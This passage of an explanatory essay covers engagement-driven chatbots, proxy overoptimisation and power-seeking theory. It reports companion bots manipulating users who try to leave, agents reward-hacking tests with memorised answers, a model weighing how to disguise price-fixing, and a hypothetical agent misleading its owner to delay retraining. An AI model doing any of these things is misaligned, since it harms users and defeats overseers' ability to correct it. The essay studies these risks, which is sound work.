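Researchers know how the models in the simulated-user experiments were trained, but those models are not real products. When they study companion apps, they can observe how real products behave but can't see how the companies trained them.

For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues had a language model play the user on six apps, including Character.AI, Talkie and PolyBuzz. After a short conversation, the model said it was leaving with a message such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 responses to these goodbyes from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six types. Some chatbots implied that the user was hurting them by leaving. Others pressed the user with questions, or carried on as if the user hadn't said goodbye.

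Training on Chai's labels could encourage this behaviour, because a reply counts as successful if the user sends any further message. But there are other possible explanations. Chai found that training on ordinary conversations made its chatbot bland, so it used a model trained on novels, whose characters often beg one another to stay. A company might also instruct a character to be clingy. Outsiders can't tell these causes apart without access to the training, but users face the same behaviour whatever the cause.

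Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions when they were about 18 to 25, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. The companions repeatedly ended their messages with a question. Some kept asking for reassurance that the user loved them. One woman's companion on Character.AI threatened suicide when she tried to break up with it, which frightened her even though she knew it wasn't a person. That character came from a book in which he had a mental illness, so the threat may have come more from the role than from any engagement objective.

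The behaviour also appeared outside apps sold as companions. When one participant told ChatGPT that he was tired of studying, it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. But when a woman wanted to spend more time with people, her Replika encouraged her and reminded her that it would always be there. Another participant thought that his companion helped his mental health and was well worth $40. The researchers recruited on forums and approached people who had posted about their relationships, so the interviews show the range of experiences but not how common each one is.

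Larger studies could show whether heavy use does harm. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a month-long randomised trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), examined loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, of the 981 participants, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The research was prompted by how human voice mode sounded, but using voice mode made no difference.

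The researchers did not randomly assign people to use the chatbot a lot or a little, so the finding about heavy use does not show whether heavy use made people lonelier, lonely people chatted more, or both. Earlier work suggests that a chatbot can relieve loneliness in the short term. If lonely people do chat more, a company that trains on how much people use its product gives extra weight to its loneliest users, whether or not it intends to.

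The Times also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and some of these cases have led to lawsuits. The reporters describe chatbots that agreed with users' delusions for weeks. The cases suggest that an agreeable chatbot can be dangerous for someone who urgently needs to be told they are wrong, although we can't tell from them how many people would have become ill anyway.

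### What the companies say they want

OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". A spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company is building ChatGPT to help users thrive and reach their goals, and that it also looks at whether they return, because this shows that the product is useful. That is a fair argument for a tool, but people also return for flattery, and a count of visits doesn't distinguish between the two reasons.

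OpenAI has made changes that left it somewhat less popular. GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, flattered users less and pushed back against delusions, and outside experts judged it safer than GPT-4o. But some users found it cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI also began letting customers choose a friendlier personality.

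Some users stayed attached to the older model. Fortune (2026) reports that when OpenAI prepared to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, about 0.1% of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used it every day, and many of them protested. Their protests expressed the same preference as their daily use, so asking users what they want would not have settled whether to keep the model.

Advertising gives companies a stronger financial reason to prolong conversations. A subscriber who pays a flat monthly fee costs the company more with every message, because each reply takes computing power. Suppose a reply costs 0.2 cents to produce, and the company earns 2 cents from an advertisement shown every five replies. Each reply then brings in 0.4 cents on average, so a longer conversation adds to profit instead of reducing it.

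In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for some American users. It promised that the advertisements would not influence answers, and said that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. The following month, Anthropic said that its chatbot, Claude, would stay free of advertisements, partly because advertising would give the company a reason to maximise engagement.

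Keeping advertisements separate from answers deals with the most obvious danger, a chatbot that recommends products from whichever companies pay most. Some designs make this separation difficult. Shi and colleagues mention reports that some conversational search services tried "sponsored follow-up questions", advertisements that also prolong the conversation. Even a strict separation would not stop a company from choosing between versions of its chatbot by how often people return, as OpenAI did in April 2025. The company could then end up choosing a version that keeps people talking, even if no advertiser had influenced its answers.

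Outsiders would need to know which user signals enter training, how much weight each gets and which measures decide whether a model is launched. In 2023, Chai published much of this for a small chatbot. OpenAI explained part of it in 2025, after an embarrassing failure, but did not give the weights.

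## When does stronger optimisation of a proxy make things worse?

A recommender with a poor objective does little damage if it optimises that objective badly. Improving its score may even help users at first, because most proxies are related to what people want. As optimisation gets stronger, the benefit may continue, level off or turn into harm. Researchers have found examples of all three, and the outcome depends mostly on what the proxy leaves out and what the system has to give up to score higher on it.

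### A proxy that leaves things out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a designer who cares about several attributes of the world but gives a system an objective that covers only some of them. One of their examples is a content recommender. Its designer cares about advertising revenue (*A*), the quality of engagement (*B*), the diversity of content (*C*) and the well-being of the community (*D*), and values them equally:

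utility = *A* + *B* + *C* + *D*

Users' attention and the space on their screens are limited, so the four attributes can't all be high at once. The paper represents this limit as *A*² + *B*² + *C*² + *D*² ≤ 100. Because of the squares, each further point of an attribute uses up more of the limit than the one before. Raising *A* from 1 to 2 takes 3 of the 100 units, while raising it from 7 to 8 takes 15.

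Revenue is easy to measure but well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer has the system maximise *A* + *B*. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the system starts from something like a chronological feed, with low revenue but plenty of diversity and well-being.

| *A* and *B* (each) | *C* and *D* (each) | Proxy (*A* + *B*) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
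| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy works well, because a small loss of diversity and well-being frees enough attention for a large gain in revenue and engagement quality. Utility peaks at 20, when all four attributes equal 5. After that, the losses outweigh the gains. The last 0.14-point rise in the proxy takes away 2 points of diversity and well-being. Because the proxy rises throughout, a designer who watched only the proxy would miss the fall in utility.

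### How much can be lost?

The general model has *L* attributes, *s*₁ to *s*_L. Utility *U*(*s*) and the constraint function *F*(*s*) are both continuous and increase with every attribute. A state of the world is possible if *F*(*s*) ≤ 0, and each attribute has a floor, *b*. The proxy covers only *J* of the *L* attributes, and it is continuous and increases with each one it covers. The system keeps raising the proxy towards its highest reachable value.

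Theorem 1 shows that if the world settles into a final state *s*\*, every attribute *k* that the proxy omits is at its floor (*s*\*_k = *b*_k). If well-being were still above its floor, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise revenue, so the state would not be final.

That need not be a disaster, since a floor can be tolerable. In the recommender example, the floors at zero limit the damage, and utility ends at 14.1, 5.9 points below its peak but only 1.9 below where it started.

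Theorem 2 gives the conditions for a loss without limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call optimisation *u*-costly if it is certain to bring utility down to *u* or lower. They prove that these two statements are equivalent:

- For every *u*, the set of states with *F*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u* is compact (closed and of limited extent).
- For every *u*, every incomplete proxy of the kind described and every omitted attribute *k*, there is some level such that optimisation is *u*-costly whenever the floor *b*_k lies below it.

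Suppose that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Then optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually reduce utility to any given level, however low, as long as some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The recommender example can't show this, because the squares make a well-being of −3 use up as much of the limit as +3. Suppose instead, in a simpler invented case, that reaching a revenue of *A* takes *A*² units of attention, and that a system gains one unit for each point by which it pushes well-being below zero. A revenue of 10 then requires a well-being of −100, for a total of −90. A revenue of 100 requires −10,000, for a total of −9,900. If well-being can't fall below −100, the loss stops at 90.

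The theorem also requires the trade-off between revenue and well-being to get steadily worse as optimisation increases. If each point of revenue always reduced well-being by one point, their total would stay the same however hard the system pushed. Worsening trade-offs seem common enough, since a fourth hour of videos is usually worth less than the first and displaces something more important, such as sleep.

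It's less clear that a feed can push anything down without limit. A program that only orders posts can waste people's time or worsen their mood, but it has little effect on things like the water supply. A system that can take more kinds of action can lower more attributes further, so the theorem is more worrying for capable agents than for recommenders. The theorem also assumes that the system never stops optimising, whereas a company may stop when further optimisation costs more than it earns.

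### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

A proxy can fail in ways other than omitting something valuable. Manheim and Garrabrant divide the effects of Goodhart's law into four kinds, which differ in whether stronger optimisation does harm or only achieves less than hoped.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when a proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will probably be better than average, but not by as much as their height suggests. If a proxy equals the goal plus independent noise, and both the goal and the noise follow bell curves with the same variance, then an item 4 points above average on the proxy will be, on average, 2 points above average on the goal. If the noise has twice the variance of the goal, the item will be only about 1.3 points above average on the goal. But a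 higher proxy score still means a better result on average, so this effect alone never makes further optimisation harmful.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation goes beyond the range in which the proxy and the goal are correlated. For example, longer answers may be better among ordinary chatbot answers, so a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher. A chatbot trained on that reward model could then write answers far longer than anyone wants. The recommender's *A* + *B* fails similarly because it is a good guide to utility only until the system pushes it too high.

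Causal Goodhart occurs when a proxy is correlated with the goal, but raising the proxy doesn't affect the goal. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer with repetition doesn't make it more informative.

In adversarial Goodhart, someone games the proxy for their own ends, as some users of X do when they write posts that bait people into replying. A capable model could game its own reward model in the same way.

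### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how performance on a true goal rises and then falls as a system optimises a proxy for it. Collecting enough human ratings would have been expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised a language model against the smaller models, and scored the results with the large one.

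One of their methods was best-of-*n*, in which the language model writes *n* replies and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. (Chai's app did this with four replies.) They measured how far the chosen replies had moved from the model's ordinary ones by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when nothing has changed. For best-of-*n* it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If *d* is the square root of the divergence, the true score follows the curve

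*R*(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *bd*)

Here *a* reflects how much the proxy helps at first, and *b* reflects how quickly it becomes misleading. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, the true score peaks at 2.5 when *d* is 5 and falls back to zero when *d* is 10. Beyond that, the replies are worse than unoptimised ones. For reinforcement learning, the curve is *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*), with its own values of *a* and *b*.

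Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, then found that it held up to 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards. Choosing the best of 60,000 replies brings *d* to only about 3.2, so a system with the invented values above would still be improving. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from where it started.

Overoptimisation was less severe when the reward model was larger or trained on more data. Making the language model larger did not increase overoptimisation. The true score peaked at almost the same divergence for the 6-billion-parameter model as for the 1.2-billion-parameter model, and the gap between proxy and true scores was about the same. This is evidence against the idea that more capable systems always exploit a proxy more, although the researchers compared only two sizes.

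These results come from models of the GPT-3 generation, but later work has extended them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the truth and asked how much the amount of preference data matters. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

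√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons in the training data and *K* is the divergence that the designers allow. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M*. If the designers also double *K*, the achievable gain rises by only about 40%. The amount of optimisation that a proxy can support therefore grows very slowly with the data behind it, while computing power for optimisation can grow quickly.

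The formula fitted the experiments well across a range of 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a gain proportional to log *M* itself fitted almost as well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than its slow growth.

Larger reward models aren't reliably harder to exploit. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of answers, one genuine and one designed to exploit the scoring. The models scored the genuine answer higher between 67.5% and 84.1% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A model with 20 billion parameters did worse on most types of attack than some models less than half its size.

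Gao's and Aouad's experiments both treat one model's ratings as the truth, so they measure only how well the proxy predicts ratings. This limitation matters for commercial systems. If users rate flattery highly, a chatbot's predicted and actual ratings could keep rising together with more training, even if the flattery was bad for them.

### When rare errors are huge

Developers often subtract a penalty for KL divergence from a model's reward to keep the model close to its original behaviour. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this protection can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as the size of the error grows.

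Suppose that errors of more than 1,000 points occur in one reply in a billion. A model that produces such a reply once in every thousand answers raises its average score by at least a point. The other 999 answers are unchanged, so the divergence is only about 0.013, compared with 0.19 for picking the better of two replies each time. If errors a thousand times larger are a billion times rarer, the model can gain the same point from one answer in a million, at a divergence of about 0.00003. If this pattern continues, the penalty for gaining that point approaches zero, and users get no benefit from the higher score.

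This doesn't work when errors are light-tailed, meaning that their probability falls at least exponentially with their size. If the probability of an error above *t* points is e^(−*t*), gaining a point in the same way requires a divergence of about 1, however extreme the error.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which too much optimisation is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. They prove that which one applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the proxy and the goal. "Catastrophic Goodhart", in which the proxy can rise without limit while the true value ends up no better than the original model's, is the weak kind despite its name.

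Kwa and colleagues also found that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty raises true quality without limit. In the two open reward models they examined, the scores looked mostly light-tailed. But Gao's team saw true scores fall, which shouldn't happen if errors are both light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa's team think this is probably because errors depend on quality.

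They show how this could happen with a reward model that is right on average at every level of quality. Suppose it scores excellent and terrible answers perfectly but makes large random errors on mediocre ones. The highest scores then go to mediocre answers that it overrates by chance, so a system optimised to get those scores produces mediocre answers.

A bounded reward would prevent extreme errors from dominating. The terms in a feed's formula that multiply a probability by a weight are already bounded, because no probability exceeds 1. Profit has no ceiling, and financial returns are heavy-tailed. But bounding a trading program's reward would create a different problem, because the program could receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

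### Do more capable systems exploit proxies more?

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents of varying size on nine flawed proxies in four simulated settings: road traffic, a pandemic, blood glucose control and an Atari game. With five of the proxies, larger agents did worse on the true goal, and with four of those five, behaviour changed abruptly once the agent was large enough.

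In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The true goal was a short average journey, but the proxy was high average speed. Smaller agents let the cars merge, while larger ones stopped them on the slip road so that motorway traffic didn't have to slow down. Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 30 metres a second, and letting one more join would slow them all to 28. Keeping that car at a standstill gives a higher average speed of 28.6, but the car never finishes its journey.

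An engineer who tested only the smaller agents would have had little warning. Checking the correlation between proxy and goal would not have helped much either, because larger agents often exploited proxies that were strongly correlated with the goal.

But two of the five failures depend on a debatable choice of goal. In the glucose task, larger agents reduced the patient's medical risk, and the researchers counted this as a failure because the extra insulin cost more. In the pandemic task, larger agents kept both hospital use and average restrictions low by acting early, and lost points because early restrictions are unpopular. With the other four proxies, larger agents did no worse on the true goal. In one version of the Atari game, where agents were told to stay alive while shooting as little as possible, larger agents even scored more points. In another version, though, the proxy gave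 too little weight to smooth movement, and longer training eventually lowered the true score.

Recent work on language models points partly the other way. In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), coding agents built 30 large programs, from a file parser to an operating system. The agents could see tests of each feature, but not a second set of tests that combined the features. Every agent passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models did better on the hidden tests, but even the strongest passed a smaller share of them than of the visible ones.

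The gap also grew with the size of the task, widening among the worst runs by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program length, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a table of memorised answers to the tests. Giving agents more attempts didn't reliably close the gap, and in several settings it got wider. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, the usual term for exploiting flaws in a reward, but some of it must be ordinary incompetence, because an agent can try to make the features work together and fail.

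The two sets of results are compatible, because the effect of greater capability depends on whether doing the task as intended earns the highest proxy score. In the traffic task, stopping the merging cars scores higher than driving well, so an agent that gets better at raising the proxy will tend to find that strategy and drive worse. In coding, a correct program passes both the visible and the hidden tests, so a good enough agent has no need to cheat.

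Models also differ in ways that general ability doesn't explain. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the tasks and never used an exploit, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero used exploits in 13.9% of cases. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that training agents directly on a visible reward reliably raised that reward, but did not improve a hidden measure of safety and sometimes made it worse.

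Short tests can also miss a problem that appears with experience. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had five models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with a memory of earlier games and a hidden way to get the answer. Three of the models often needed several games to find this shortcut. Once they had used it, they almost always used it again, while the other two models never used it.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) presents the most alarming theoretical result, though it concerns systems far more capable than these. It considers an agent that knows its environment well and maximises a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. The paper gives conditions under which almost any such objective leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough, unless the designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they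 want. Random or simple behaviour is safe under the same conditions. For example, a humanoid robot with random settings would just fall over, but a highly capable robot with a random goal might drastically change the world to achieve it.

The argument assumes that most outcomes are nearly worthless and that a capable agent can reach almost any of them. That is plausible for a superintelligent agent with wide powers, but it doesn't hold for a program that chooses among a few thousand posts. The result also doesn't cover objectives that score actions directly, such as imitating what people do.

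### When does a proxy stay safe?

Optimising a proxy can help if the effort is limited. When the true goal improves at first and then declines, stopping during the improvement captures most of the benefit. Even in the bleak setting that Marklund and colleagues study, limiting an agent's capability by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. Knowing when to stop is difficult because the proxy keeps rising after the true goal peaks, so a company has to measure the true goal separately at least some of the time.

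A related safeguard is a KL penalty, which discourages the system from moving far from its original behaviour. It works if the proxy's errors are small near that behaviour and light-tailed beyond it. In Gao's experiments, though, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, and didn't produce a better true score for the same amount of change in behaviour.

A proxy is also safer if the attributes it leaves out tend to rise with the ones it covers. In Pan's experiments, agents did not exploit proxies that were very highly correlated with the goal. However, the correlation was often lower for trained agents than at the start of training, because training had led them to situations where the proxy and the goal diverged. A platform checking whether clicks still track satisfaction should therefore look at the posts its feed now favours, rather than posts in general.

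Designers can also try to stop the system from changing whatever the proxy omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the omitted attributes stay constant and the proxy values the others correctly, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. But it's hard to protect many things that nobody has written down, and holding them constant can prevent improvement. In the recommender example, keeping diversity and well-being at 7 would leave no room to improve anything, since the feed already uses all the available attention.

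### Revising the objective in time

People can instead change the proxy as the world changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend their model so that a designer looks at the state of the world at regular intervals and can keep the proxy, replace it or switch the system off. The right choice depends on each attribute's sensitivity:

sensitivity of *s*_i = (∂*U*/∂*s*_i) / (∂*F*/∂*s*_i)

This is the utility gained per unit of the limited resource spent on attribute *i*. Theorem 3 applies if the proxy covers the *J* attributes with the highest sensitivities and values them as the designer does, and if the system is efficient, meaning it lowers an omitted attribute only to raise one in the proxy. Any increase in the proxy within some distance of the current state then also increases utility. By revising the proxy often enough, the designer can keep increasing utility until the most sensitive attributes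 are no longer clearly more sensitive than the others.

In the recommender example, sensitivity is 1 divided by twice the attribute's value. At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement quality (*A* and *B*) and 0.07 for diversity and well-being (*C* and *D*), so *A* + *B* is the right proxy. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the designer should stop optimising. If the designer checks only after *A* and *B* have reached 6, diversity and well-being are now more sensitive (0.13 against 0.08), and switching the proxy to *C* + *D* raises utility again.

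Combining revision with protection for omitted attributes works even better and leads to the best possible state. The designer puts the most and the least sensitive attributes in the proxy and holds the rest fixed. For example, from the same feed, maximising *A* + *C* brings both attributes to 5 and utility to 18, and then maximising *B* + *D* brings utility to 20.

Retraining a reward model on fresh human judgements is a practical version of this idea. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance *d* into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds *bd* log *k* to the true score. With *b* = 0.1, *d* = 5 and four rounds, the gain is about 0.7. The calculation assumes that each round follows the same curve, which they did not test. Retraining also does not reduce regressional Goodhart.

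If the system can destroy well-being for a negligible gain in revenue, the best result these guarantees offer is zero, which the designer gets by switching the system off at once. The guarantees also require that the system change the world slowly enough for people to react, and that the designer can see the attributes the proxy omits. But companies often omit attributes because they can't measure them.

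Institutions can be slow to revise an objective even when they do see a problem, as Facebook was with "meaningful social interactions".

Revision also fails if the system can prevent people from changing its objective. This isn't a concern with a ranking formula, whose weights an engineer can quickly edit, but it is more serious with an agent that can plan ahead, because changing the agent's objective would usually lower its score on the current one.

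## What would a powerful AI do with such an objective?

Researchers who fear severe harm from AI mostly worry about systems that, unlike a feed, make plans, act in the world and take account of what people are about to do. They describe three main ways a commercial objective could lead to harm that is very hard to undo. A system could gather money and influence because these help it raise its score. It could change what people believe because that is easier than serving them better. Or thousands of ordinary systems could together leave people with little say in how their society runs, even if no system planned it.

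### Money, influence and staying switched on

The argument about money and influence has five premises:

1. A company gives a capable system that plans ahead the objective of raising profit or engagement over a long period.
2. Money, influence and freedom from interference would all help the system to raise that number.
3. The system works this out and is able to get them.
4. Nothing else that it values is strong enough to hold it back.
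5. By the time people try to stop it, they can't.

Premise 2 applies the idea of instrumental goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, names Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom as the idea's most prominent advocates. They argued that a few things, such as staying in operation, keeping one's present goals and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal. Most of these are forms of power, so researchers call pursuing them power-seeking.

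Suppose an agent runs an online shop that earns $100,000 a day. Its owner plans to retrain it to care about customer satisfaction as well as earnings, after which the shop would earn $80,000 a day. Under the agent's current objective, the retraining costs $20,000 a day, or $7.3 million a year. A plan that includes a misleading report to delay the retraining therefore scores higher than an honest plan, and the agent could choose it without fearing death or resenting its owner.

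*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses Stuart Russell's example of a machine that fetches coffee. Such a machine needs to survive only until the coffee arrives. A much broader and longer-term goal, such as a company's profits over ten years, gives a system reason to acquire far more resources and keep them for longer.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this argument into mathematics. Their agent moves between a limited number of states and collects a reward in each. If someone switches it off, it stays in one state for ever. They define the power of a state *s* as

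POWER(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × E[*V*\*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)]

*R*(*s*) is the reward for the current state, and *V*\* is the highest total reward the agent could collect from that point on. Each step's reward has a fraction *γ* of the weight of the one before, and E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent can't control where it already is.

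If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, because the agent can get only that state's reward, which is 1/2 on average. A state from which the agent can choose freely between two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With nine states to choose from, the power is 0.9.

The theorems rely on swapping rewards between states. For example, an agent might be able to end up in any of four states, one of which is shutdown, with rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0 assigned in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in six of the 24 possible orders, and in the other 18 the agent does better by staying on. Turner and colleagues prove that in many larger environments, too, it is optimal under most reward functions to keep options open and avoid shutdown.

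The theorems assume a finite world that the agent can fully observe and an agent that always acts optimally. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites later work that extends the results to some imperfect agents and to agents with learned goals. But the theorems count possible reward functions and don't show which ones developers are likely to produce, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good one. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents with long horizons would accumulate resources at others' expense.

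In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that counting the states available to an agent is much use in predicting its behaviour. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 97 states and the rest of the world has three, and rewards are assigned at random, the best state will be in Dreamland 97% of the time. So either developers could make AI safe by teaching it about Dreamland, or the number of available states is a poor guide to what a sophisticated agent will do.

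Both the theorem and the objection are less relevant to a commercial objective, because it isn't random. Counting sheep and being switched off both earn nothing, however many ways there are to count sheep, so an agent that cared only about profit would avoid both while its business was making money. Money also helps such an agent more directly than it would help one that wanted to prove theorems. Premise 2 is therefore more secure for a profit maximiser than for an agent with unknown goals.

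The consequences for people are less clear. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that even random desires would bias a rational agent towards leaving less to chance and preserving its desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds some bias towards keeping options open, but argues that disempowering humans could reduce an agent's options because it might leave fewer agents to interact with. This seems especially relevant to an engagement maximiser, which needs an audience. But if its objective is the recorded number of clicks, a capable system might find it easier to generate them with software than to keep a human audience.

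### How far would it go?

Thorstad separates three claims that writers often treat as one: that power would help with many goals, that capable agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He writes that he would find more money useful but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An AI system with several values might refrain from seizing power for similar reasons.

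He accepts that a simple instruction fixed into a system, such as maximising watch time, could be badly wrong. But he sees no reason to assume that a superintelligent system would need its goals in such a crude form. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being superintelligent with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly. When he suggested infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

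The refusal shows that the model understood the moral problem, but it is weak evidence of what a system would do if its score depended on ignoring one. In simulated businesses, Claude Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and illegal, then considered how to disguise it. The models that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' approval usually justified their harmful advice as good for the user. A company that trains a system on sales or watch time also creates the crude kind of goal that Thorstad thinks a superintelligence might not need. However, a bottled-water cartel is far less harmful than the disempowerment of humanity, and the argument needs some reason to think that a system's other values would also fail to restrain it at that scale.

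Tarsney offers a partial defence of the argument. He proves that no useful measure of power can rank every pair of options. For example, whether a bigger budget or better access to politicians gives an agent more power depends on what the agent wants to achieve. Knowing that an agent seeks power is therefore often not enough to predict what it will do. It is more informative when the agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, because an agent that could bring about any outcome could bring about the one it preferred. On this account, the argument is of little use for predicting the behaviour of a shopkeeping agent with a small budget and an email account, but more useful for a system that runs a large part of an economy.

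Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments like Bostrom's first need an account of what it means for something to "promote" a goal. An extra dollar clearly promotes profit, but it is much less obvious what promotes a goal such as "healthy engagement".

### Would a trained system pursue its reward?

Premise 1 relies on an unstated assumption that training a system to increase a number gives it the goal of increasing that number. Training doesn't necessarily do this. A chatbot trained on subscription renewals may learn habits, such as greeting people warmly and mentioning new features, without any plan to increase renewals. Such a system would have no reason to resist retraining.

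But training can also produce a goal that nobody chose. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. A chatbot trained on renewals might similarly learn to keep people talking, even when long conversations cost the company money. This objection weakens the prediction that a system trained on profit will pursue profit, but whatever it pursues instead could still be harmful.

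Some agents, like those in Vending-Bench, get their objective as a written instruction, so nobody has to guess whether they have learned it. Tarsney cites Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argue that such agents are easier to align reliably. A model can understand "maximise profit" as "maximise profit honestly and within the law", but a reward signal alone can't convey those limits. The advantage would shrink if the owner trained the agent using its bank balance as the reward.

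### Persuasion as the cheapest way to score

The argument about persuasion needs less from the system, because influencing people doesn't require it to escape anyone's control:

1. The objective counts what people do, such as clicking, buying or voting.
2. Changing people's minds is often cheaper than giving them something better.
3. A capable AI system can persuade very well at little cost.
4. Training or planning leads the system to use persuasion, including persuasion that harms the person.

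Suppose an app's owner wants 1,000 more customers to renew. Improving the app enough to win them would cost $50,000. Its chatbot could instead talk to customers who are about to leave, at 5 cents a conversation, and persuade one in twenty to stay. The renewals would then cost $1 each, or $1,000 in total. This is fine if the chatbot reminds people of a feature they would enjoy, but a renewal counts the same toward the objective if the chatbot gets it by frightening them about losing their photographs.

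There is now good evidence for premise 3, at least for written conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

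| Persuader | Shift towards the persuader's side, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

These figures compare each group with people who chatted about a neutral topic. The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but it didn't produce a statistically significant improvement.

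The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words a message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. Training a system only on its success in persuading would therefore do little to make its claims accurate.

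In the last experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence on average, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence. The result shows that an AI system can change what people do with their money, though £1 is a small amount.

The effects mostly faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither affected a new decision about donating about four and a half months after the first. This is reassuring about permanent changes in belief, but less so about sales or votes, because the effect only has to last until the person acts. A system that talks to its users every day could also repeat its arguments,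 though most people won't spend 14 minutes reading a stranger's arguments unless they are paid.

### Does manipulation work better than argument?

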